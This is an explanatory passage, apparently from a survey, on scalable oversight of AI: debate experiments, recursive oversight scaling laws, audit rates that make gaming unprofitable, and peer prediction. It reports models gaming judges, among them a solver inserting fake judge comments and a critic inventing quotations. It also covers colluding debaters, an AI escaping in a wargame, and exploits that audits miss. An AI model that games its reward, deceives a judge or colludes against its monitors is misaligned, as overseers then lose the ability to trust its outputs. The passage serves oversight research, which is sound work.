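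Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested several protocols on 100 grade-school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as the agents, some of which had a calculator. They used a version of the ASD based on squared errors, which has a maximum of 2. Four forms of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. A judge that heard a single argument scored 1.23, and a judge that heard nothing scored 1.24, which reflects only how far it already agreed with the agent. Consultancy, where the judge could also question the consultant, scored only 0.28 to 0.37. Hearing from a one-sided adviser in this way was much worse than hearing nothing, which is partly why debate looks so good compared with consultancy. Debate's lead over the judge that heard nothing is small, and with 100 questions and one judge model it may not be reliable.

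The ASD has limits too. It relies on models that argue for falsehoods when told to, and a model that lies without being told to might do it better. It is also an average, so a protocol could score well while strongly rewarding a few dangerous lies. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later work look at the worst cases.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues studied debate as a way to label answers, as a developer might during training. A stronger model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a weaker judge that could see both the problem and the answer decided whether the answer was right. In consultancy, the solver also defended its answer. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic, deciding whether it agreed with the answer and arguing for its view.

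They measured the judge's performance with *macro-F1*, which separately scores how well it identifies right answers and wrong answers, then averages the two scores. Plain accuracy would overstate the performance of a judge that approves everything. If 70% of the answers are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%, because it never identifies a wrong answer.

Debate helped with three of the five pairs of models. The last two columns show how often the judge worked something out for itself, among verdicts that were correct:

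| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

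The first three gains are statistically significant, but the Qwen gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In these three pairs, debate reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected hardly changed. For training, accepting fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the behaviour that produced it.

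The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It isn't enough that a model checks answers better than it produces them, because this was true in all five pairs and debate still failed in two. In those two, the critic was about as good as the judge working alone, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. In the other three, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's.

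In *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe one case where a critic helped the judge and one where it didn't. In the first, the task asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposed program tested only whether s was less than n, although the sum is always at least 2n − 1. Working alone, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, where the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program. In the second case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave a wrong result for n = 0. The judge rejected this objection with high confidence, citing a special case for n = 0 that the program didn't contain.

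In the pairs where debate worked, essentially all of the gain came from the critic's first message. Removing every later rebuttal left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. An objection such as "try n = 3 and s = 3" gives the judge something to test, and further argument rarely matters after the judge has tested it. Replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't close the gap on the coding tasks, so the extra computation doesn't explain why debate worked.

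Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend an audit before using debate on a new kind of task. The developer first collects a small set of answers known to be right or wrong and compares the critic's macro-F1 with that of the judge working alone. If the critic does better, the developer runs some short debates and reads the transcripts to see whether the judge tests objections or just repeats them. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs of models are too few to establish that these two conditions always determine whether debate works, but the audit takes little effort.

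These experiments don't measure resistance to gaming, because the critic was free to give its own assessment and no one had trained it to win. When a judge's performance closely follows an honest critic's, a dishonest critic might be able to mislead the judge just as much.

### Checking a few facts can make the judge worse

A small experiment with invented worlds suggests that a judge needs to know which facts are worth checking. It used page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which had the descriptions, argued for the right and the wrong answer. The judge had no description, but in some runs it could ask another model whether the text supported a particular statement. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won:

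| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the 20-question figure, which comes from 39. Both judges made more mistakes with one, two or five questions than with none.

The judge's checks went wrong in two ways. Sometimes the judge checked a statement by the honest debater that was true in substance and got back a misleading "no". For example, it asked whether the text said that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text said the penalty had been paid but didn't mention any dispute, so the reply should have been "not addressed". At other times, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of the argument. The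 larger judge was more prone to the first problem and the smaller judge to the second.

The first problem is partly due to the model that answered the questions, but the second is more relevant to debate itself. In the theoretical protocols, the rules make the debaters narrow their disagreement to a claim it depends on, so a true answer to the final question helps settle the dispute. Here the judge chose what to check, and a dishonest debater could offer it many true statements that didn't hurt the debater's own case.

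### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether debate can correct a judge's mistaken beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides. Each of the 507 human participants answered before and after the argument, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic.

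People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, and went from 51% to 49% after consultancy. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise could come from people abandoning a false belief and guessing. When the researchers asked a different group about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered, 58% answered correctly, but the confidence interval ran from 49% to 67%. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, judgements that people rated at 85 or more out of 100 for confidence after the debate were right 75% of the time, but these made up only 28% of all judgements. A developer could accept these high-confidence judgements and spend more on checking the rest.

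Results for AI judges varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. The stronger judges already knew most of the answers, so they could learn little from a debate, which also exposed them to a well-argued case for the wrong side. Gemma had plenty of room to improve, but it may have been too weak to tell good arguments from bad ones. Neither result contradicts Elasky and colleagues' findings, but Carro and colleagues didn't measure whether their AI judges tested the arguments.

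### Training the debaters to win

Most of those experiments used debaters that had not been trained to persuade a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that added this training. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a fixed judge. They used the correct answers only to measure progress.

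In the ordinary version, the model played Alice and wrote a solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who read the solution and wrote a critique before the vote. If Alice got 0.75, Bob got 0.25.

Without Bob, Alice learned to game the judge. She inserted comments written to look as if they came from the judge. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 as it checked less. With Bob, such tricks did not become common, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

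Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate (74.7%) than without it (72.6%). A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap to that model. The model trained with debate also kept the accuracy it had gained, which matters more in practice because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. Some of this stability might come from slower training, since the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and spent only half of each batch on Alice's solutions. Slower training alone would less easily explain the higher peak.

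The benefit also depended on restricting Bob. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to game the judge unless developers restrict them. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They note that this experiment used easier problems, most of which the model could solve before training.

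Bob didn't become honest even in the successful runs. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end he rarely did. He pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about ambiguous wording. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, Bob began to invent quotations and falsely accuse Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting Alice reply made this weak judge more reliable and brought her accuracy close to the level reached with the normal judge. With the normal judge, her reply made no difference, which fits the finding that rebuttals add little once a judge can test the first objection.

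In a separate test, the researchers trained Bob on the correct answers to classify solutions as right or wrong, and he learned to do so accurately. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, so persuading the judge was harder to learn than recognising correct solutions. In preliminary runs where the critic stayed fixed while Alice trained, the results were about the same as with no critic or worse. One critique from a fixed model may therefore be enough to label finished answers, but a solver in training can apparently learn to get past it.

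### Does the failure of prover-estimator training count against the protocol?

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train models in the prover-estimator protocol. In this protocol, one model, Alice, breaks a claim into parts, and another, Bob, estimates how likely each part is to be true. Both began as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model. They debated answers to reading-comprehension questions about long passages, and a stronger model, standing in for the human judge, decided whether the parts were true. Bob trained in every round to bring his estimates closer to those verdicts. Alice trained every fifth round, for at most 20 updates in a run of 100 rounds.

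Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear trend. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour barely differed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3B model, one of Alice's sub-claims was unrelated to the claim it was supposed to support, and Bob's estimates were all close to 50% even though he could see the passage.

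Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't reliably turn into behaviour that models can learn. They also call the failure structural rather than a result of small scale, but their evidence doesn't support this. An incentive only works on players who can respond to it, and these models couldn't yet divide a claim sensibly or judge the pieces. In the abstract, they mention strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover hardly changed, so it can't have learned many. They acknowledge that the result doesn't refute the protocol, and list small models, shallow debates and unreliable verdicts among the limitations. They also didn't test arguments with hidden flaws, the problem the protocol is meant to solve.

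The game used in training also differed from the one in the theorem. Bob learned directly from verdicts on the sub-claims, whereas the theoretical protocol needs only one human verdict, at the end, and otherwise checks whether Bob's estimates are consistent. The theorem also assumes that Bob has much more computing power than Alice, but in the experiment the two models were the same size.

The protocol may still be part of the problem, though. In theory, an honest Alice earns only slightly more than a dishonest one, and the difference shrinks as questions get longer, so even a capable model could find the reward hard to learn from. Guan and Hou's experiment can't separate the effect of a weak reward signal from the effect of using weak models. An experiment would count against the protocol only if its models could already break down arguments and estimate probabilities well, and Alice still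 gained by defending false claims after Bob had time to adapt. Guan and Hou propose working towards this in stages, starting with sub-claims that a program can check and training Bob on his own before he faces Alice.

### Judges that oversee other judges

Debate uses one AI to help a judge evaluate another. *Recursive oversight* repeats this, so that each system the judge comes to trust helps supervise a more capable one. Two proposals from 2018 set out its standard forms. In *iterated amplification*, by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, a person splits a hard task into easier ones, copies of the current AI do those, and the combined result is used to train a better AI for the next round. In *recursive reward modelling*, by Leike and colleagues, AI systems trained on tasks that people can evaluate help people evaluate harder ones. Guan and Hou warn that in the first, people may not know how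 to split up tasks beyond their own ability, and that in the second, an error in an early reward model may pass into later ones.

If every layer has to be right, small failure rates add up. If five layers are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With ten layers, this falls to 60%. To keep five layers at 95% overall, each would have to be right about 99% of the time.

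More layers also make each step smaller, which should make each step safer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, set out to measure this trade-off. They model oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable opponent that tries to get past it. Each player has an *Elo rating*, the measure of strength used in chess. If the overseer's rating in the game is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

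p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A player wins half the time against an opponent with an equal rating, and one time in eleven when it is 400 points behind. A model's rating in a game depends on its general ability, which the researchers measured using Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model can play at all, then rise in a straight line as general ability increases, and level off once the model plays as well as anyone can. Language models' ratings in a simple counting game followed this pattern.

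Nested oversight across n layers succeeds only if the overseer wins all n games, so its probability of success is the product of the n separate probabilities. Suppose a game favours the overseer so much that it has a 400-point advantage against an opponent of equal general ability, and that each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both sides. The target system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer:

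| Layers | Step in general ability | Overseer wins each game | Overseer wins every game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |

Two layers of oversight work better than one, but beyond two, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller steps between layers. If the game favoured neither side, one layer would succeed 9% of the time and two layers 6%. Adding layers therefore helps only when the game already favours the overseer.

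Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings for four games and then calculated how often nested oversight would succeed against a system 400 points more capable:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault that another model has put into a program | 10.0% |
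| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

In debate, more capable overseers did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Stronger attackers produced working faults more often, though they weren't better at hiding them. Wargames showed the same favourable trends as debate, but its overseers had the lowest success rate, so each side's starting level must matter as well as how fast it improves.

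These percentages are projections. A summary by Subhash, Josh and David, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, lists models with general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two of them are 400 points apart. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers got past the weakest overseers barely more than half the time, and the 10% figure depends on the trends continuing beyond the models tested. According to the summary, success falls to almost nothing at a gap of around 1,000 points. The debate result also comes mainly from one set of questions about common misconceptions. On another set, more capable judges did hardly any better.

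### Errors that several layers share

The product formula assumes that the outcomes of the games are independent. Real layers may be models from one family with similar training data, so they may fail on the same cases. The effect of these shared failures on the overall failure rate depends on how the layers are combined.

When every layer in a chain has to be right, the chain is right more often if the layers share the same errors. Five layers that each have a 5% error rate are all right 95% of the time if they fail on the same cases, but only 77% of the time if their errors are independent. However, shared failures are easier to exploit, because a system that finds a kind of case that fools the first layer can get past all of them.

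Shared errors do much more damage when the layers serve as backups for each other, so that a flaw gets through only if every layer misses it. Five checkers that each miss 5% of flaws would all miss the same one about three times in ten million if their errors were independent. If their errors were identical, together they would still miss 5%, the same as one checker. Even if only 1% of flaws get past every checker of this kind, adding more of them can't reduce the failure rate below 1%.

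Carro and colleagues tested debate with panels of AI judges. They told some judges true things about a topic and others false things, so that each panel was almost evenly split. After reading a debate, the judges either voted or discussed the question. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference under any of the methods. In seven-judge panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, discussion changed accuracy from 51% to 48%, which may be chance. In panels of the same size with five different models, it raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

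The judges tended to side with the majority, which did harm when they were all copies of one model. In seven-judge panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. The mixed panels also gave the judges different personas and started from a higher accuracy, so using different models may not be the only reason they did better. Requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. For people, a simple vote after the debate raised accuracy from 43% to 63%, and discussion added nothing.

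Collusion is a more serious problem than shared error, because a colluding layer sees the flaw and lets it through. Its error rate on ordinary tests therefore doesn't predict how it will behave when it has a reason to cooperate with the system it is checking. In a chain, one untrustworthy layer could approve an untrustworthy successor, and every later check would depend on systems it had helped select. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge, but do not model this.

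Debate discourages collusion because, in Kenton and colleagues' version, Alice's and Bob's rewards from the judge always add up to 1, so they can't both earn more by cooperating. The researchers tested something close to collusion by instructing Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to lead the judge to the wrong verdict, which meant defending Alice whenever she was wrong. With the weakened judge, training still brought Alice to roughly the same peak accuracy as in a normal debate. She learned to ignore her instructions and solve the problems, presumably because that was an easier way to win. Bob kept inventing errors, and the judge's verdicts were worse than in a normal debate.

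Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test because the model was prompted to mislead and had not learned to do so in training. The opposing rewards also exist only during training, so afterwards a model that monitors another copy of itself gets no reward for reporting it.

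## How much checking makes gaming unprofitable?

A developer can have a cheap judge score every output and an expensive judge re-examine a random share of them. If the system can't predict which outputs the expensive judge will re-examine, every attempt at gaming carries a risk of getting caught, and the developer has to decide how large that risk should be.

Suppose the cheap judge pays 1 for each output it accepts. Honest attempts sometimes fail, so they earn h on average. Gamed outputs always get past the cheap judge. The developer audits a share p of all outputs, an audit exposes gaming with probability d, and exposure replaces the reward of 1 with a penalty of F. The average reward for gaming is then

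(1 − pd) − pdF = 1 − pd(1 + F).

Gaming doesn't pay when this is no more than h, which means

p ≥ (1 − h) / (d(1 + F)).

| Average reward for honest work (h) | Chance that an audit exposes gaming (d) | Penalty (F) | Share of outputs to audit (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 3 | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 56% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | Impossible (over 100%) |

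Auditing only a fraction of a model's judgements can save a lot of money. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) puts the price of a human judgement at $5 and a model's at one cent. At those prices, having people judge 10,000 outputs costs $50,000. Having a model judge them all and people audit 25% costs $12,600. Raising the penalty from 1 to 3 lowers the audit rate needed to 12.5% and the total cost to $6,350.

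Hard tasks need the most audits, because a system that would probably fail anyway gives up little by gaming. If a developer sets one audit rate for all tasks based on the average success rate, gaming will still be profitable on the hardest ones. Letting the system decline a task for a small reward reduces the auditing needed. If honest attempts earn 0.1 on average but declining earns 0.3, the required audit rate falls from 56% to 44%. However, the system will then decline every task where its chance of success is below 30%.

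According to the formula, a huge penalty could also replace nearly all the audits. With h = 0.6 and d = 0.8, auditing 1% of outputs is enough if F is 49. But a model in training learns from the rewards and penalties its outputs receive, and at that audit rate, 100 gamed outputs in a row have a 45% chance of escaping the penalty. Training could reinforce gaming many times before the first penalty.

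### The exploit that audits are worst at finding

The value of d depends on the exploit. An audit might expose stored test answers 80% of the time but a subtly misquoted source only 10% of the time. A system that can do both will learn to misquote sources, so the developer has to use d = 0.1. With h = 0.6 and F = 1, the formula then gives an audit rate of 200%, which is impossible. Even if the developer audits everything, F must be at least 3.

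No audit rate or penalty will deter an exploit if d is zero for it. This happens when the expensive judge misses the same exploit as the cheap one. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, a better judge applied the same flawed rubric more faithfully, so auditing with that judge would not have exposed the padding the rubric rewarded.

A developer can also use the formula to choose between audits. If an audit costs C, the average audit cost per output is pC, which is proportional to C/d. When h = 0.6 and F = 1, a $5 audit with d = 0.8 requires a rate of 25% and adds $1.25 per output. A $1 audit with d = 0.3 requires a rate of 67% but adds only $0.67. The quick audit is the better choice unless there is an exploit it never finds, in which case the developer still needs some thorough audits.

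### Giving the auditor a reason to look

So far we have assumed that the developer sets the audit rate. If the auditor is a trained model, it will audit only as often as its rewards make worthwhile. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, starting from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment.

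In this model, a solver answers questions and an auditor decides whether to send each answer for a full check. Suppose the solver's reward is normally 1 but falls to −1 if a check exposes misbehavior, and misbehaving adds 0.4 whether or not it is caught. The solver then does better by behaving if the auditor checks more than 20% of answers (0.4/2), which is the earlier condition with d = 1.

The auditor gets 1 for each bad answer it catches, pays 0.1 for every check and loses another 0.5 if the answer was good. If a share a of answers is good, a check earns it

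(1 − a) − 0.5a − 0.1 = 0.9 − 1.5a

on average. This is positive only while a is below 60%. Once the solver behaves better than that, the auditor does best to stop checking, which makes misbehaviour profitable again. The two incentives balance when 60% of answers are good and the auditor checks 20% of them.

Raising the solver's penalty from 1 to 3 leaves the share of good answers at 60%. It only reduces the balancing audit rate from 20% to 10%, because fewer audits now have the same effect. To get more good answers, the developer has to either change the auditor's rewards or take the decision away from the auditor and draw the audits at random. A reward of 10 for each catch, for instance, raises the share of good answers at balance to 94%.

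Errors in the check weaken deterrence. Suppose the check condemns 80% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. Deterrence depends on the difference between these rates, so the effective value of d is 0.7. If 10% of honest attempts also turn out bad, and 10% of dishonest ones turn out good, d falls to 0.56. Deterring the solver then requires an audit rate of about 36% instead of 20%.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose using the auditor as a screen. It flags suspicious answers, and an expensive judge reviews all of those plus a random share ρ of the rest. The random selection is hidden from both models. Suppose the auditor flags 70% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, and ρ is 5%. The judge then reviews 71.5% of the bad answers. If a fifth of all answers are bad, it reviews 26% of the total. A purely random review of the same size would cover only 26% of the bad answers.

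The random reviews matter most if the auditor stops flagging anything, either because it is lazy or because it is cooperating with the solver. The judge still sees 5% of the bad answers and can penalise the auditor for missing them. But this may not be enough to deter the solver. If the solver gains 0.4 from misbehaving and the judge is perfect, the solver's penalty would have to be at least 7. The paper also warns against recording unreviewed answers as correct. It notes that estimates of overall quality are noisy because each randomly reviewed answer has to stand for 1/ρ answers (here 20).

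The paper's experiments didn't test this screening arrangement. They used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small coding model, as a solver and an auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined, and the auditor either accepted the program or wrote one test that it expected the program to fail. Reference tests determined whether each program was correct. A separate algorithm kept switching between eight sets of rewards to find the one that led to the best behaviour.

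With these changing rewards, the share of wrong programs among all the solver's responses, including those where it declined, fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It ended at about 60% with either of two fixed sets of rewards, and at 62.2% when only the solver trained. With one of the fixed sets, the auditor lost its incentive to test as the solver improved, as the theory predicts, and midway through training it was skipping the test 99.7% of the time.

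Much of the improvement came from the solver declining more often. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate coding benchmark, it gave wrong programs 56.8% of the time, compared with 84.0% for one of the fixed-reward versions, but it also solved fewer problems overall. Each result comes from a single training run. The experiment shows that an auditor's rewards matter, but because the reference tests ran on every program, it doesn't measure how much checking random audits would save.

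### Dividing audits between different claims

A developer who can fix the audit rates in advance still has to decide which outputs to check most. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses this choice in the case of applicants for benefits or credit who may misstate their circumstances. The mathematics would also apply to AI agents whose rewards depend on how difficult they report their jobs to have been.

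Suppose jobs are easy, medium or hard, and pay 1, 2 or 3. An audit always exposes a false report, and the agent then loses 4. An agent with an easy job gets 1 if it reports honestly. If it claims the job was medium, and the developer audits a fraction p of medium claims, it gets 2 − 4p on average. The developer must therefore audit 25% of medium claims to make this lie unprofitable. Claiming the job was hard pays 3, so the developer must audit 50% of hard claims. Nobody gains by falsely claiming a job was easy, so those claims need no audits.

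At exactly these rates, agents gain as much from lying as from honesty, so they might all choose to lie. Das and colleagues assume that agents will settle on whichever stable pattern of behaviour is worst for the auditor. Under this assumption, some cases have no optimal audit policy. In the paper's two-grade example, an audit rate of exactly 25% gives the auditor a worst-case value of only 0.25 per agent. Slightly higher rates bring the value close to 1.875, but it keeps rising as the rate falls toward 25%, so no rate is best.

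The paper's algorithm therefore finds a nearly optimal policy. It tries each way of splitting the grades into those whose holders report honestly and those whose holders lie, combined with each grade the liars might all claim. For each combination, it calculates the audit rates that would produce that behaviour and the auditor's resulting payoff. With m grades and n agents, it comes within 2nε of the best achievable payoff, for any small ε, in time proportional to m². The best policy may tolerate some lying if preventing it would lower the auditor's payoff. If the auditor doesn't know how many jobs of each grade there are, a learning version of the algorithm can adjust the audit rates over repeated rounds, and its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

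Higher penalties always help in Das and colleagues' model, because the auditor can double the penalty and halve the audit rates without changing any agent's choice. This differs from Agarwal and colleagues' result because Das and colleagues' auditor commits to its policy in advance and keeps to it even when almost everyone is honest.

A limited audit budget can be enough to keep agents honest but too small to stop them once they all lie. Suppose 700 agents have easy jobs, 200 have medium ones and 100 have hard ones. If everyone is honest, slightly more than 100 audits will keep them that way by covering just over half of the hard claims and a quarter of the medium ones. But if all 1,000 agents claim that their jobs were hard, 100 audits cover only 10% of the claims. A hard claim then earns 2.6 on average, so no lying agent gains by telling the truth. The auditor needs more than 250 audits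 to rule this out, because with 250 or fewer, agents with medium jobs earn at least as much by claiming that their jobs were hard.

The larger number is the safer guide for AI systems because training changes every copy of a model at once, whereas human claimants may change their behaviour one at a time.

### Buying precision or buying robustness

Instead of paying for audits, a developer could spend more on the cheap judge. The simplest way is to have it score each answer several times and average the results, since a language model often gives different scores to the same answer. Saha and colleagues show how to divide a fixed number of queries among many answers to minimize the largest error in any average score.

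The rule gives each answer a share of the queries proportional to the variance of its scores. With 100 queries and two answers whose scores have variances of 1 and 4, the first gets 20 and the second 80. Both averages then have a standard error of about 0.22. An equal split would give 0.14 and 0.28, so the rule reduces the larger error by about a fifth. In practice the variances are unknown, so the full algorithm, ROBIN-HOOD, first queries the judge equally often about every answer to estimate them. It then uses each new query on the answer with the most uncertain average.

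They tested this on 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a public set of rated answers, using 30 stored ratings per answer from each of two small models. For GPT-4.1 nano's ratings of helpfulness, the largest error was 0.265 with 50,000 adaptive queries and 0.291 with 100,000 queries divided equally. The paper concludes that the method halves the number of queries needed, but this holds in only four of the eight combinations of model and quality rated. In the other four, the error was 6% to 22% larger with half the queries.

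These errors are distances from the judge's own long-run average. The paper assumes that this average is the true score and that all error is random. If a judge consistently overrates padded answers, averaging over more queries won't correct that bias.

Better precision can make gaming more reliable. Suppose an honest answer deserves 8 and a padded one deserves 5, but the judge gives the padded one an extra 4 points. Its scores vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 2. If the judge scores each answer once, the padded one wins 64% of the time. If it averages 100 scores for each, the padded one wins more than 99.9% of the time.

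Averaging repeated queries does protect against one kind of gaming, resubmitting work until the judge gives a high score by chance. With the same random variation, the best of ten single scores for one answer is about 3.1 points too high on average. If each score is an average of 100 queries, the error falls to 0.3 points.

Using a larger model as the judge can also reduce systematic errors, but the benefit varies a lot. A judge's computation grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters if it reads and writes the same amount. In Wang's experiments with the smaller model, switching to a Qwen judge that used 4.7 times as much computation roughly halved the share of wrong answers accepted late in training, while switching to an OLMo judge that used 7 times as much reduced it by only about a tenth. The way a judge uses its computation also matters. In Liu and colleagues' experiments,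 a small judge that reasoned before scoring held up better than a larger one that didn't. Each of these comparisons changes the judge's skills along with its computation, so they don't show how much computation a judge needs in general to resist gaming.

### Paying for the truth with a single check

A developer can also check less by choosing rewards that make honest reporting the most profitable. Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali introduced *rational proofs* in 2012 for this purpose. In a rational proof, the judge pays for every claim but pays the most, on average, for true ones, whereas the judge in an ordinary proof system almost always rejects false claims.

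Take the regulator who wants to know what share of a company's million messages were accurate. An AI reports a share y. The regulator picks one message at random and asks an expert about it, then sets b to 1 if the message was accurate and 0 if it wasn't. The AI's payment is

1 − (y − b)².

If the true share is t, the average payment is

1 − t(1 − t) − (y − t)².

The AI's report affects only the last term, so its best report is y = t. If 44% of the messages were accurate, reporting 44% scores 0.7536 on average, while falsely reporting 51% scores 0.7487. One expert question is enough to make honesty optimal, whereas the random checks for a single untrusted AI needed dozens.

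But the difference is only 0.0049, so if the AI also gains 1 from claiming a majority, the regulator has to multiply all the payments by more than 204 to outweigh that gain. Smaller lies are much harder to deter. In the contract with one ruinous clause out of 2,000, claiming that every clause is fair overstates the true share by 0.0005 and reduces the AI's average payment by 0.00000025, so the multiplier would have to be more than 4 million. Azar and Micali's approach covers problems such as counting how many of the 2ⁿ settings of n true-or-false variables satisfy a formula. With 20 variables, a count that is off by one reduces the average payment by about one part in a trillion.

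The method assumes that the AI knows the true share and acts to maximize its average payment. But a model in training must learn from experience which reports earn the most. In the example with the messages, an honest report earns either 0.69 or 0.81, depending on which message the regulator draws. With this much variation, it would take hundreds of payments to detect a difference of 0.0049, and each payment requires an expert's answer.

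### Comparing answers when nobody knows the truth

*Peer prediction* rewards participants for how well their reports predict each other's, so it doesn't need an expert to check any of them. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, apply this idea to AI outputs. They ask a language model, which they call a critic, whether two responses seem to come from the same source, such as two summaries of one article. The score is

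(share of real pairs it recognises) + (share of mismatched pairs it recognises) − 1.

If the critic recognises 90% of real pairs and 80% of mismatched ones, the score is 0.7. A lazy agent that wrote "this article discusses recent events" every time would score about 0, because its summaries would look equally related to every article.

The guarantee rests on the *data processing inequality*, a theorem that changing a message without new information about its source can't increase what the message reveals about that source. An agent that has read an article can leave out or distort what it knows, but this can't make its summary share more information with another agent's. Honest reporting is therefore at least as good as any distortion, whatever the other agent does. The theorem covers only agents that each rework what they have read, without coordinating. It also applies to the information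 the responses actually share, which the critic can only estimate.

The score above is a lower bound on a measure of shared information that can't exceed 1. The more common measure, mutual information in bits, has no upper limit, and Robertson and Koyejo prove that it is much harder to certify from samples without assumptions about the responses. Doubling the number of samples raises the most that any method can reliably certify by only two bits.

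They tested the method on ten tasks in translation, summarisation and peer review. GPT-4o-mini wrote responses under about 30 different instructions per task, some faithful and some deceptive or lazy, and also served as both the critic and an ordinary judge of quality. They measured how often a pair of faithful responses scored higher than a pair with one faithful and one bad response, where 50% is chance. With the critic, this happened 70% to 77% of the time on nine tasks and 54% of the time on peer review. The critic beat the ordinary judge on nine of the ten tasks, even though the judge could see the source text.

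The researchers then disguised summaries of Reddit posts by flipping letters between upper and lower case, adding tags or padding, or inserting repeated patterns:

| Disguise | Critic that asks about a shared source | Judge with the source text | Judge without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped letters | 71% | 60% | 46% |
| Added tags | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| Padding | 76% | 65% | 51% |
| Repeated patterns | 71% | 54% | 50% |

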